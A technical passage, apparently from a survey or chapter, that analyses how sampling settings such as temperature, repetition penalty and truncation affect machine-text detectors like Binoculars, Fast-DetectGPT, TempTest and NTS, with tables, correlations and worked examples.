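RAID covered one strength of repetition penalty and two ways of choosing tokens, greedy decoding and pure sampling. Dubois and colleagues tested settings between those two and beyond them. They took 2,000 English human texts from RAID, with the matching prompts, and had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, write a counterpart to each text under each of 37 settings. This produced 74,000 machine texts of up to 512 tokens, with only the setting varying for each prompt.

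The 37 settings are pure sampling and six values each of six methods. Temperature runs from 0.5 to 1.3, the repetition penalty from 1.05 to 1.30, top-k from 10 to 1,000 and top-p from 0.3 to 0.95. The other two methods are less common. Locally typical sampling, which Meister and colleagues proposed, keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy. Eta-sampling drops every token below a probability floor, which is lower when the model is less certain.

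The experiment tested two zero-shot detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. Both used Llama-3.2-3B as the scoring model and its instruction-trained version as the second model. These conditions favor the detectors, and an unfamiliar generator can't explain any failures.

### Three ways to count variety

Dubois and colleagues first measured how varied the words in each text are. They used MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, which is the average length of the stretches into which a program divides a text. The program reads from the start and tracks the number of distinct words in the current stretch divided by the number of all words in it. When this ratio falls below 0.72, the stretch ends and a new one starts at the next word. In the sentence "the whale was found by the whale was found on the beach", the first stretch ends at the seventh word, with five distinct words out of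 seven, or 0.71. In an example from the documentation of LexicalRichness, a Python module for such measures, a 57-word passage with 39 distinct words has an MTLD of 46.8.

Simpson's index is the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same, and a lower value means more variety. The whale sentence has 12 words. "The" occurs three times, "whale", "was" and "found" twice each, and the other three words once. The index is therefore (9 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 144, or 0.17. Longer texts score much lower, and the human texts from RAID average 0.0066, or about one matching pair in 150.

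The last measure is the share of distinct words that occur only once. In the whale sentence, three of the seven distinct words do: "by", "on" and "beach".

The table sets these measures beside the detectors' AUROCs. Simpson's index appears as a percentage.

| Setting | Perplexity | MTLD | Simpson | Used once | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 14.32 | 94.6 | 0.66% | 34.9% | – | – |
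| T = 0.5 | 2.64 | 28.2 | 0.96% | 30.6% | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| T = 0.7 | 4.10 | 38.5 | 0.87% | 32.6% | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| T = 0.9 | 11.07 | 70.2 | 0.73% | 36.1% | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| T = 1.0 | 38.08 | 121 | 0.57% | 38.1% | not reported | not reported |
| T = 1.1 | 612 | 685 | 0.22% | 38.9% | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| T = 1.2 | 7,049 | 7,081 | 0.04% | 35.2% | 0.006 | 0.261 |
| T = 1.3 | 14,476 | 15,265 | 0.02% | 32.5% | 0.002 | 0.167 |
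| Penalty 1.05 | 108 | 428 | 0.31% | 38.2% | 0.071 | 0.444 |
| Penalty 1.20 | 547 | 4,374 | 0.04% | 33.2% | 0.016 | 0.477 |

MTLD and Simpson's index both cross the human value between T = 0.9 and T = 1.0. The share of words used once is a poor guide, since it is nearly the same at T = 0.7 and T = 1.3.

The largest MTLD values can't be real lengths, because the texts at T = 1.3 average only 443 tokens. A text with almost no repeated words never falls below the 0.72 ratio, so the usual procedure extrapolates from how far the ratio has dropped by the end. If 1% of the words in a 400-word text are repeats, the ratio has fallen 0.01 of the required 0.28, and the extrapolated length is about 11,200 words. Any value above about 400, including the 428 for the mildest repetition penalty, therefore shows only that the text hardly repeats a word. Dubois and colleagues describe the text at that penalty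 setting as ironically repetitive, but its Simpson index is half the human value, so it repeats words less often than people do.

### The jump between T = 0.9 and T = 1.1

A temperature change of 0.2 is enough to take Binoculars from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong. In the five-word whale example, the detectors' scores passed the human value only between T = 1.5 and T = 2. The change is much more abrupt with a real vocabulary because it has a long tail of unlikely tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The chance of drawing from the tail is 3% at T = 0.9, 10% at T = 1, 24% at T = 1.1 and 61% at T = 1.3. Each odd word also makes the next one harder to predict, so the effect accumulates along the text.

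Dubois and colleagues give no zero-shot score for pure sampling (T = 1.0), so their results don't show exactly where in this range the detectors fail. The nearest settings are top-k at 1,000, where Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.636 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.756, and the mildest eta-sampling, where they had 0.767 and 0.780. Pure sampling cuts off less of the tail than either, so its scores are probably lower, which would put Binoculars between 0.02 and 0.64. In the *DMAP* experiments, both detectors scored well below 0.5 on pure samples from three larger open models, which suggests the lower part of that range.

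RAID's results suggest the opposite, since Binoculars caught 72.4% of the purely sampled text from RAID's base models. The two results need not agree, because RAID used different generating models and a different pair of scoring models for Binoculars. The difference could also come from the Hugging Face default of top-k 50, which Kempton and colleagues warn about. On Llama text with top-k at 50, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.954. Dubois and colleagues seem to have turned this default off, because their texts at T = 1.0 are more varied than their top-k 50 texts, with an MTLD of 121 against 76.

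Both detectors do well below T = 1 and under ordinary truncation. Binoculars stays above 0.9 for top-k up to 100, and for top-p it scores 0.994 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.973 at a threshold of 0.9. It usually leads Fast-DetectGPT by three to nine points. Dubois and colleagues suggest that Binoculars leads because it computes the expected surprisal over the whole vocabulary, whereas their version of Fast-DetectGPT estimates it from random draws, which seldom reach the tail.

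### A reversed score and a missing signal

At T = 1.1, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.02, which means it separated the two groups almost completely but in the wrong order. The machine texts got high, human-like scores because the scoring model gave their words lower probabilities than the detector's method assumes. An AUROC of 0.44 is a different kind of failure, in which the scores barely separate the groups.

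Under a repetition penalty of 1.05, most of the machine texts had Binoculars scores above the usual threshold of about 0.9. Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold for unusually high scores would catch them.

Using two thresholds has two drawbacks. First, some human writing is unusual enough to score above the upper threshold, so a school that tolerates 5% false accusations would have to split that 5% between the two thresholds. Second, no pair of thresholds works at every temperature. If machine text scores below human text at T = 0.9 and above it at T = 1.1, then at some temperature in between the average scores are equal, and text from that setting falls among the human scores. This overlap is beginning with top-k at 1,000, where the AUROC is 0.636.

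Fast-DetectGPT's 0.444 under the same penalty is a different problem, because the distributions of its human and machine scores overlap so closely that a second threshold wouldn't help. Stronger penalties don't help either. As the penalty rises from 1.05 to 1.25, the AUROC goes from 0.324 to 0.390, 0.477 and 0.517, although the text gets steadily stranger. This is probably because the score corrects for expected surprisal, which rises along with actual surprisal in strange text.

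A third method, DNA-GPT, failed at a lower temperature than either. It has the model write its own version of part of the text and counts the word sequences that the two versions share. When the rewriting used a temperature of 0.7, the AUROC was 0.87 on text generated at T = 0.5, 0.49 at T = 0.9 and 0.17 at T = 1.1. This is consistent with shared phrases becoming rare as the temperature rises.

### Why entropy predicts the failures

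Dubois and colleagues correlated the detectors' AUROCs with properties of the text across settings to find out what makes text from some settings hard to detect. A correlation of −1 would mean that the AUROC falls in a straight line as the property increases.

| Property | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.46 | −0.61 |
| Average entropy | −0.91 | −0.94 |
| Perplexity, by rank order | −0.94 | −0.94 |
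| Average entropy, by rank order | −0.98 | −0.97 |

Judging by the first two rows, entropy seems to matter much more than perplexity. Dubois and colleagues think Hans and colleagues intended this, since Binoculars corrects for text that is surprising only because its subject is unusual. High average entropy indicates that odd words have accumulated, leading the model to spread probability over many possible next words.

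The last two rows weaken this conclusion. They rank the settings by each property and ignore the size of the differences, and perplexity then does almost as well as entropy. Most of the gap between the two comes from perplexity's scale. Perplexity rises 24-fold between T = 1.1 and T = 1.3, while Binoculars' AUROC falls only from 0.020 to 0.002, so a straight line fits badly. Entropy is on a logarithmic scale, so it avoids this problem. Across the six temperatures in the table that have scores, Binoculars' AUROC has a correlation of −0.68 with perplexity and −0.96 with the logarithm of perplexity.

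A few extreme texts can also distort average perplexity. For typical sampling, it is 6.49 at a threshold of 0.8, 307 at 0.9 and 19.70 at 0.95. There is no reason to expect a spike at 0.9, and one text with a perplexity of 600,000 in a set of 2,000 would be enough to cause it.

Simpson's index predicts Binoculars' performance even better than entropy does, with a correlation of 0.97, and can be computed without a language model. For Fast-DetectGPT the paper reports −0.946, but the minus sign is probably an error, since the two detectors' scores rise and fall together. Zero-shot detection therefore works on text that repeats words more than human writing does and breaks down on text that repeats them much less.

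How easily text is detected depends on the direction in which a sampling setting moves the model's probabilities, and hardly at all on how far it moves them. Total variation distance measures how much probability a setting shifts from some tokens to others. In the whale example it is 0.27 at T = 0.5 and only 0.11 at T = 1.5, yet the low temperature makes text easier to detect. In the Llama experiment, the correlation between this distance and AUROC was close to zero for both detectors.

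Detection also got worse as the two scoring models disagreed more about the next token, with correlations of −0.85 for Binoculars and −0.90 for Fast-DetectGPT. Dubois and colleagues conclude that the detectors score disagreement between the models as evidence of human writing. The formula for Binoculars makes this doubtful. Its denominator equals the second model's entropy plus that model's divergence from the scoring model. All else equal, more disagreement increases the denominator and lowers the score, which makes the text look more machine-like. The disagreement may instead be another effect of strange text.

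Dubois and colleagues also tried to fix the detectors by replacing the scoring model's probabilities with an average over all 37 settings. This helped slightly where the detectors already worked. At T = 1.1, Binoculars rose only from 0.020 to 0.034, and Fast-DetectGPT got a little worse. Only 9 of the 37 settings, the high temperatures and the repetition penalties, hurt the detectors, so the average still mostly reflects ordinary text.

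Using entropy as separate evidence may work better. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) combines log-perplexity with a statistic based on entropy. Across ten conditions, the method detected more machine text on average than any other detector tested except the commercial product Originality, and its results varied comparatively little with the generator and sampling method.

### A classifier trained on one setting or on all of them

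For the trained detector, Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa classifiers on half of the texts and tested them on the other half. They trained a separate classifier for each setting, with the same human texts every time, and tested it on every other setting. The table gives the average accuracy by type of setting, with training settings in rows and test settings in columns.

| Trained on | T < 1 | T = 1 | T > 1 | Penalty | Top-k | Top-p |
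|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T < 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| T = 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| T > 1 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Penalty | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Top-k | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Top-p | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Typical | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Eta | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
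| All settings mixed | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The settings fall into two groups. Low temperatures and all the truncation methods produce similar text, and a classifier trained on one of them recognizes the others. High temperatures and repetition penalties form the second group. When a classifier is trained on one group and tested on the other, its accuracy is often close to chance. One trained on text from T > 1 is right 52% of the time on text from T < 1. If half the test texts were human and it wrongly flagged 5% of those, it caught only 9% of the machine texts.

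Pure sampling lies between the groups, and training on it gave the best results of any single type of setting, with accuracy of 0.87 or better everywhere. In the GPT-2 experiment by Ippolito and colleagues, by contrast, a classifier trained on pure samples did worse than guessing on top-k text, and the one trained on nucleus text transferred best. The Llama texts were about twice as long, which may have given the classifier more to learn from, but the experiments also used different generators and classifiers.

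Training on a mixture of all settings almost completely solved the problem. The classifier was at least 95% accurate at every setting and 96% accurate on average. Mixed training had helped less on GPT-2 text, where it avoided the worst failures but lowered accuracy elsewhere. Dubois and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the settings whose word variety was closest to that of the human texts. It was 94% accurate on average, but only 87% accurate at T = 1.2 and 80% at T = 1.3. Readers would easily reject text generated at these temperatures, but the classifier did worst on it, presumably because it had seen nothing similar in training.

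The detector trained in *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) performed almost as well on unfamiliar temperatures as on matching ones. Its training texts were sampled at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 and its test texts at 0.01, 0.4 and 1.0, or the other way round. None of these temperatures is above 1, so the test doesn't cover the group of settings where the Llama classifiers failed. It does include T = 1.0, where the Llama classifiers trained at lower temperatures lost 16 points. The difference may come from the detector, the texts or the wider spread of temperatures in training.

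The mixed classifier had a weakness unrelated to sampling. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the human test texts, BBC articles, with news articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, average accuracy dropped to 72%. The machine texts were the same, so if the classifier still recognized 96% of them, and there were as many human texts as machine ones, it must have flagged about half of the human news articles as machine-written. About a tenth of its training texts were news, so only the source was new. Dubois and colleagues suspect that it had mostly memorized what its human training texts were like. This weakness matters more to a teacher or an editor than the sampling results, because it is easy to collect machine texts at many settings but impossible to collect every kind of human writing.

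### One small model

Llama-3.2-3B has about three billion parameters and was not trained to follow instructions, and all the texts are in English. Other experiments support the results at lower temperatures. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports AUROCs for log-probability on news text by two other open models. For OPT-2.7B, the AUROC was 0.94 at T = 0.7, 0.79 with top-p 0.96 and 0.68 with top-k 40. For Gemma 7B, the corresponding figures were 0.88, 0.67 and 0.56. Text from both models was much easier to detect at the lower temperature than with mild truncation.

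*The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 1.86 million texts from six open models under 59 settings. Its classifiers use only a text's average log-probability under OPT-2.7B and a diversity score, which multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences. In the whale sentence these shares are 8/11, 8/10 and 8/9, so it scores 52 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. Human texts average 94.

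Classifiers trained separately for each model, genre and setting had an average AUROC of about 0.97. When Garcés Arias and colleagues trained on all the settings of five models and tested on the sixth, the average was 0.93, and adding the sixth model to the training data did not improve it. A classifier trained only on text from GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, reached 0.949 on the newer models, within 0.002 of classifiers trained on those models. If the signs of machine writing carry over this well between models, a result from one small model is less of a concern than it seems.

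That reassurance covers only part of the range. The study used no temperature above 1.0 and no repetition penalties, and it didn't test the region where Binoculars reversed. It also generated text with the software's default settings, which may have added truncation that the nominal setting doesn't show.

In the same study, Garcés Arias and colleagues ran five open models over human fiction, news and encyclopedia articles and counted the tokens that each truncation rule would have excluded. Top-k excludes 18.1% of the human tokens at 10 and 8.1% at 50, and top-p excludes 8.0% at a threshold of 0.9 and 3.9% at 0.95. In a separate analysis with three sizes of GPT-2, top-k at 10 excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". Even with top-p at 0.95, a 200-token human passage would contain about eight tokens that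 the model could not have produced. This helps explain why truncated text stays detectable over a wide range of settings.

### Nonsense at high temperature

The most extreme figures in the Llama experiment come from text that few people would use. Dubois and colleagues print samples that continue a prompt for the abstract of a paper on image segmentation. The sample at T = 1.2 begins as a clumsy but recognizable abstract and soon turns into fragments of code, stray symbols and unrelated words. An AUROC of 0.006 on this text is weak evidence about the danger of machine writing that people might take for human, because a reader would need no detector to recognize such text as machine-written. The sample at T = 0.5 repeats the whole abstract, including the prompt. The sample at T = 0.9 could pass for a real abstract, and at that setting Binoculars still had an AUROC of 0.945.

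The repetition penalty is more serious. At a penalty of 1.05, the sample reads like an ordinary, rather muddled abstract, apart from an invented word, "constraintigraph". Yet Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.071 and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.444. Dubois and colleagues judged quality from samples like this one and from the measures of word variety. Nobody rated the texts, so the share of readable ones at each setting is unknown. That share matters most at a penalty of 1.05 and a temperature of 1.1.

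### Reversal in a study of how predictability fluctuates

*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (Luo, Meng and colleagues, August 2026) reports the same reversal for a different kind of detector. The detector, SpecDetect, is based on the observation that most words in a human text are predictable, but now and then a writer picks one to which a language model assigns a very low probability. SpecDetect treats the log-probabilities of successive tokens as a signal, like a sound wave, and measures its energy. Low energy indicates machine text.

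By a standard theorem, the energy of the signal equals the variance of the log-probabilities multiplied by the number of tokens. The detector therefore measures how widely a text's log-probabilities vary and ignores their order, although its name suggests that the signal's frequencies matter. Longer texts also get higher scores, so a fair comparison needs texts of equal length, which Luo and colleagues used.

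Their explanation divides the tokens into a head, the probable ones that top-p sampling would keep, and a tail. If a share g of a text's tokens come from the tail, the variance is

(1 − g) × V(head) + g × V(tail) + g(1 − g) × (M(tail) − M(head))²

where V is the variance of the log-probabilities within each group and M is their average. The last term is usually the largest, because the two averages are far apart.

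Suppose the head has an average of −1 and a variance of 1, and the tail an average of −6 and a variance of 2. A human text with 10% of its tokens in the tail has a variance of 3.35. A machine text with 3% in the tail has a variance of 1.76, so the detector correctly ranks it as more machine-like. If a high temperature raises the machine text's tail share to 20%, its variance becomes 5.20 and the ranking reverses. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that head and tail tokens behave the same way in human and machine text.

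Luo and colleagues had Llama 2 13B continue the openings of 150 news articles, 150 stories and 150 Reddit answers at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.4, then scored the text with GPT-J, an older model. Every detector got worse as the temperature rose, and above T = 1.2 the results could reverse. Detectors based on variation got worse more slowly than those based on average log-probability. Looser sampling also made text from Qwen3 8B harder to detect, but less so.

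In the Llama-3.2-3B experiment, Binoculars had already reversed at T = 1.1. The reversal probably came later in Luo and colleagues' temperature tests because they kept top-k sampling at 50 throughout. However high the temperature, the model could choose only among its 50 most probable tokens, which excluded most of the low-probability tail. The detectors and scoring models also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of truncation. Still, detectors won't necessarily start to fail at a temperature of 1.2, because the text also depends on the other sampling settings.

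## Detectors that look for the trace of temperature itself

The detectors in the 37-setting experiment respond to temperature only indirectly, through its effect on how predictable a text is. Two other detectors, TempTest and normalized temperature sensitivity (NTS), use temperature in their formulas. TempTest compares how well pure sampling and sampling at a chosen temperature each explain a text. NTS scores the same text at a low and a high temperature and measures the change. The two methods are closely related, and each needs only one run of one scoring model.

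### The coin behind TempTest

Kempton and colleagues presented TempTest in May 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics. Their derivation supposes that a fair coin decides how a language model writes a text. The model uses pure sampling if the coin lands heads and samples at a known temperature τ below 1 if it lands tails. Someone who has the model and the finished text must work out which way the coin fell.

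Let P be the probability of the whole text under pure sampling, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Temperature sampling raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and divides it by

ε = Σ p(j)^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary at that step. If E is the product of ε over all the steps, the probability of the text under temperature sampling is

Q = P^(1/τ) / E

Heads and tails were equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the probability of tails is Q / (P + Q), which equals

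1 / (1 + E × P^(1 − 1/τ))

This is above one half when E × P^(1 − 1/τ) is below 1. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens turns that condition into the TempTest score, which is the average over the text's tokens of

ln ε − (1/τ − 1) × ln p

where p is the probability of the token that actually occurred. A negative score points to temperature sampling and a positive one to pure sampling.

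In the whale example at τ = 0.5, ε is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.325. Its logarithm is −1.12 and 1/τ − 1 is 1, so "beach" scores −0.43, "shore" +0.49 and "ice" +1.87. The coin gives the same answer. "Beach" has a probability of 0.50 under pure sampling and 0.77 at T = 0.5, so if the text were this one word, the chance of tails would be 0.77 / (0.50 + 0.77), or 0.61. For "ice", it would be 0.13.

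The expected score per token is +0.21 for pure sampling and −0.17 for sampling at T = 0.5. A hundred similar, independent tokens at T = 0.5 would score about −17 in total, which makes tails more than 10 million times as likely as heads. The expected score has the right sign whatever the model's probabilities, because each token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under pure sampling to its probability under temperature sampling.

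The term ln ε adds information that log-probability lacks. It is near 0 where one token dominates and far below 0 where many tokens are plausible. It is also the rescaling factor that causes normalization distortion by varying from step to step. Kempton and colleagues plotted 300-token human texts and Llama 3.1 texts written at T = 0.8. The two groups overlapped heavily on log-probability alone, but a straight line separated them when they added ln ε as a second axis.

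### Results on 50-token texts

For the main test, Kempton and colleagues had five open models continue the openings of news articles, Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories at T = 0.8. They cut the texts to 50 tokens because most good detectors score almost perfectly at 200 or 300 tokens, which makes them hard to compare. The table gives the average AUROC. In the first column, the model that generated each text also scored it. In the second, Llama 3.1 generated the texts and four older models scored them. TempTest used the correct temperature in both.

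| Detector | Same model | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.813 | 0.712 |
| DetectGPT | 0.698 | 0.558 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.936 | 0.809 |
| TempTest | 0.945 | 0.815 |

TempTest's leads over Fast-DetectGPT are small, and most of each lead comes from a single case. When the model that wrote the text also scored it, TempTest had an average AUROC of 0.892 on Llama 3.1 text and Fast-DetectGPT 0.858, but the average lead on the other four models was below 0.003. When a different model scored the text, three quarters of the lead came from news articles scored by OPT-2.7B, where TempTest reached 0.831 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.775. The lead averaged less than 0.002 across the other eleven combinations of text and scoring model.

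Kempton and colleagues expect TempTest to stay effective longer than rival detectors. They argue that log-probability should separate human and model text less well as models imitate people more closely, whereas the difference between pure and temperature sampling doesn't depend on the model's quality. Their main concern is that people may stop using temperature and top-k sampling. The Llama 3.1 result fits this argument, but it covers only one model.

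On text that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated at T = 0.8, TempTest and Fast-DetectGPT tied at 0.791 with GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021, as the scoring model. Both did worse with Llama 3.1, where TempTest led by 0.692 to 0.648. The choice of scoring model therefore mattered more than the choice of detector.

### Scoring at the wrong temperature

Kempton and colleagues tested how much a wrong guess at the temperature matters by generating text with Llama 3.1 at T = 0.8 and scoring it at a range of values of τ. The AUROC hardly changed until τ reached 1, where it dropped to 0.5. At τ = 1 every text scores exactly 0, because ε is the sum of the unchanged probabilities, which is 1, and the factor 1/τ − 1 is 0.

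The formula also explains why other wrong temperatures do so little harm. The factor 1/τ − 1 is the same for every token, so dividing the score by it doesn't change how texts rank. What remains is

−ln p − R, with R = −ln ε / (1/τ − 1)

The first part is the token's surprisal. R is a Rényi entropy, the kind Guo and colleagues used in their Uncertainty detector. In the whale example, R is 1.12 nats at τ = 0.5. It approaches the ordinary entropy, 1.33 nats, as τ approaches 1, and the surprisal of the top token, 0.69 nats, as τ approaches 0. The scoring temperature therefore changes only the baseline that TempTest subtracts from the surprisal.

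For τ just below 1, TempTest ranks texts by surprisal minus entropy, which is the numerator of Fast-DetectGPT's score with the sign reversed. TempTest therefore loses all signal only at τ = 1, rather than declining gradually as τ approaches 1.

In practice, TempTest and Fast-DetectGPT are close to being the same detector. On the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 texts scored by GPT-Neo, TempTest at τ = 0.9 came within 0.006 of Fast-DetectGPT in all six tests. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran both detectors with Falcon-7B as the only scoring model and τ at 0.8. Their three benchmarks contain text by models released between 2022 and 2025. TempTest had AUROCs of 0.439, 0.727 and 0.877, and Fast-DetectGPT had 0.428, 0.727 and 0.877.

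TempTest doesn't always work best when its scoring temperature matches the one used to generate the text. When Llama 3.1 scored the GPT text, the average AUROC was 0.712 at τ = 0.6, 0.692 at the correct 0.8 and 0.677 at 0.9. Assistants tend to be overconfident, so the text they generate at T = 0.8 may resemble text sampled from a base model at a lower temperature. Kempton and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

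### Where human text falls

The score is based on a choice between pure sampling and temperature sampling, and people write by neither method. Kempton and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why human text should score more like pure samples than like temperature samples. They rely on their experimental results and on the intuition that people don't write by sharpening probabilities.

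This weakens one advantage that Kempton and colleagues list for TempTest, its natural threshold at 0. Bayes' rule justifies that threshold for telling pure samples from temperature samples. For human text, the threshold is an empirical finding, and they warn that 0 may not be the best cutoff, particularly when the scoring model is not the one that generated the text.

The resemblance is also only rough. Human text was less surprising to GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B than their own pure samples were, so for such models it probably lies between pure samples and low-temperature samples. The gap between human and generated text is large enough to detect samples at T = 0.8, but it should narrow as the temperature rises toward 1.

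In a small test, Kempton and colleagues compared essays that non-native English speakers had written for a language exam with versions rewritten by GPT-4. TempTest flagged fewer of the human essays than Fast-DetectGPT did, but both detectors did poorly on the rewritten ones. The researchers call the result preliminary.

### The same argument for top-k

The coin argument also works for top-k sampling, with the total probability of the k kept tokens replacing ε. A passage containing only top-k tokens is more likely to come from top-k sampling when those totals are small, because a person or a pure sampler would often have chosen a token outside the top k.

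This helps with a weakness of methods that count ranks, such as GLTR. Among 500 human-written stories, 61 contained a run of at least 30 consecutive tokens all in Llama 3.1's top 50. A rule that flagged such runs would have wrongly labeled all 61 stories as machine-written. Kempton and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write a replacement for each run with top-k at 50, then compared the typical total probability of the top 50 tokens in the human and machine versions. This separated the two with an AUROC of 0.695, while rank alone could not separate them at all.

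They could not get useful results for nucleus sampling, where the total varies too little from step to step to leave a clear trace.

### Scoring a text at two temperatures

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text using Temperature Sensitivity*, compute a text's average surprisal with the scoring model's temperature set to 0.7 and again at 1.4, then take the absolute difference. They expect this difference to be larger for machine text than for human text.

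In the whale example, the probability of "beach" is 0.63 at T = 0.7 and 0.41 at T = 1.4, so its log-probability is 0.44 higher at the low temperature. "Ice" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.08, and its log-probability is 1.21 lower at the low temperature.

Their argument rests on a derivative. If u is the logit of the token that occurred and ū is the average logit, weighted by the probabilities at temperature T, then

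d(ln p)/dT = (ū − u) / T²

Raising the temperature lowers the probability of tokens whose logits are above the average and raises the probability of those below it. Ma and colleagues argue that machine text consists mostly of tokens with logits well above the average, because greedy, top-k and top-p decoding all favor the most probable tokens. Human word choices fall nearer the average, so their probabilities change less. With Falcon-7B as the scoring model, 600 machine texts tended to be more sensitive to temperature than 600 human texts.

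At T = 1 the derivative is −0.64 for "beach" and +1.66 for "ice", which are these tokens' contributions to Fast-DetectGPT's numerator with the signs reversed. Under pure sampling from the scoring model the derivative averages exactly 0, the value Ma and colleagues expect for human text. Their argument, like TempTest's, explains why text sampled from sharpened or truncated probabilities stands out, but it doesn't distinguish human text from pure samples.

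The final score subtracts the change that the scoring model would expect and divides by its standard deviation:

NTS = (|change| − expected change) / standard deviation

Ma and colleagues added the normalization step because the best threshold for the raw change varied between genres and generators. Across six combinations, normalization reduced the standard deviation of the best threshold from 0.030 to 0.018. That comparison is weak because the two scores have different scales. Relative to the average threshold, the spread rose from 18% to 27%.

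### Results on RAID and HART

On 2,000 human and 2,000 machine texts from RAID, NTS had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.807 for Binoculars and 0.800 for Fast-DetectGPT. Its F1 score was 0.78, only slightly above the 0.77 for Binoculars.

The other main benchmark, HART, has 4,000 texts of each kind and defines "machine-written" in three ways.

| Texts that count as machine-written | Binoculars | NTS |
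|---|---|---|
| Only texts written entirely by a model | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| Texts that a model drafted, even if later reworded to seem human | 0.711 | 0.794 |
| Any text that a model wrote or polished | 0.780 | 0.801 |

The large gain is in the middle row, where a detector must distinguish reworded machine drafts from human drafts polished by a model. On wholly machine-written text the two detectors perform about equally, with Binoculars slightly ahead on F1 score, 0.83 to 0.81.

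NTS also depends heavily on its scoring model. On stories by Google's Gemini, the AUROC was 0.980 with Falcon-7B, 0.954 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.731 with GPT-2 XL. It was only 0.767 with the version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions. Ma and colleagues recommend large base models for this reason.

The NTS paper compares NTS with seven other zero-shot detectors, but not with TempTest. It also states that no existing zero-shot method considers the scoring model's temperature, although TempTest had appeared more than a year earlier.

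### How the two scores are related

The missing comparison matters because one score contains the other. At temperature τ, a token's log-probability is (1/τ) × ln p − ln ε. Its log-probability at a temperature of 1 is simply ln p. The difference is

(1/τ − 1) × ln p − ln ε

which is the TempTest score with the sign reversed. If Ma and colleagues had used 1 as their higher temperature, their unnormalized change would have been the absolute value of the TempTest score. "Beach" shows this at τ = 0.5, where its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.77, its log-probability rises by 0.43, and its TempTest score is −0.43. With a higher temperature of 1.4, the change is the TempTest score at τ = 1.4 minus the score at τ = 0.7.

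Normalization then removes most of the two temperatures' effect. At each position, the change for a token is 0.71 × ln p plus a constant, where 0.71 is 1/0.7 − 1/1.4. Normalization cancels both the constant and the 0.71, just as the temperature canceled when Zhou and colleagues rewrote Fast-DetectGPT's score.

Without the absolute value, the cancellation in NTS would be complete, at least in the official code. According to Tang and colleagues, that code computes the expected change and the standard deviation from the scoring model's probabilities at a temperature of 1. NTS would then be the same as Fast-DetectGPT with one scoring model, apart from a slightly different way of averaging over tokens.

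If the two temperatures mostly cancel, the choice of pair should hardly matter. That would explain a result that Ma and colleagues present as robustness. Across the nine pairs of temperatures they tried, the AUROC stayed between 0.963 and 0.982. Even the pair 1.05 and 1.10 gave 0.979, though it is hard to see how those two would help detect text written at a low temperature.

NTS's advantage over a one-model Fast-DetectGPT therefore comes mainly from the absolute value. Tang and colleagues ran TempTest and NTS on the same texts. The table gives AUROCs and, in brackets, the percentage of machine texts each detector caught while wrongly flagging at most 5% of human texts.

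| Benchmark | Fast-DetectGPT, one model | TempTest | NTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN: eight open models | 0.43 (21%) | 0.44 (20%) | 0.68 (34%) |
| DetectRL-X: four commercial and open models | 0.73 (25%) | 0.73 (22%) | 0.73 (20%) |
| HART, wholly machine-written texts | 0.88 (77%) | 0.88 (75%) | 0.93 (82%) |

NTS is clearly ahead on GEN and HART. On DetectRL-X it ties on AUROC but detects the fewest texts at the strict threshold. Tang and colleagues' own detector, which compares each token's probability with and without the earlier context, does much better on all three, with AUROCs of 0.92 or more.

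### What the absolute value does above T = 1

Ma and colleagues take the absolute value once for the whole text, so that rises and falls in token probability cancel. They explain that if they took it token by token, a human text with some rising and some falling probabilities would show a large total change. They don't compare their method with keeping the sign.

The table shows the difference in the whale example, using the same invented human choices ("beach" at 40%, "ice" at 15%) and averaging over many tokens. The change is the log-probability at T = 0.7 minus the log-probability at T = 1.4.

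| Text | TempTest, τ = 0.5 | Change with its sign | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | −0.17 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pure sampling | +0.21 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| T = 1.5 | +0.39 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| Human | +0.44 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| T = 2 | +0.48 | −0.22 | 0.22 |

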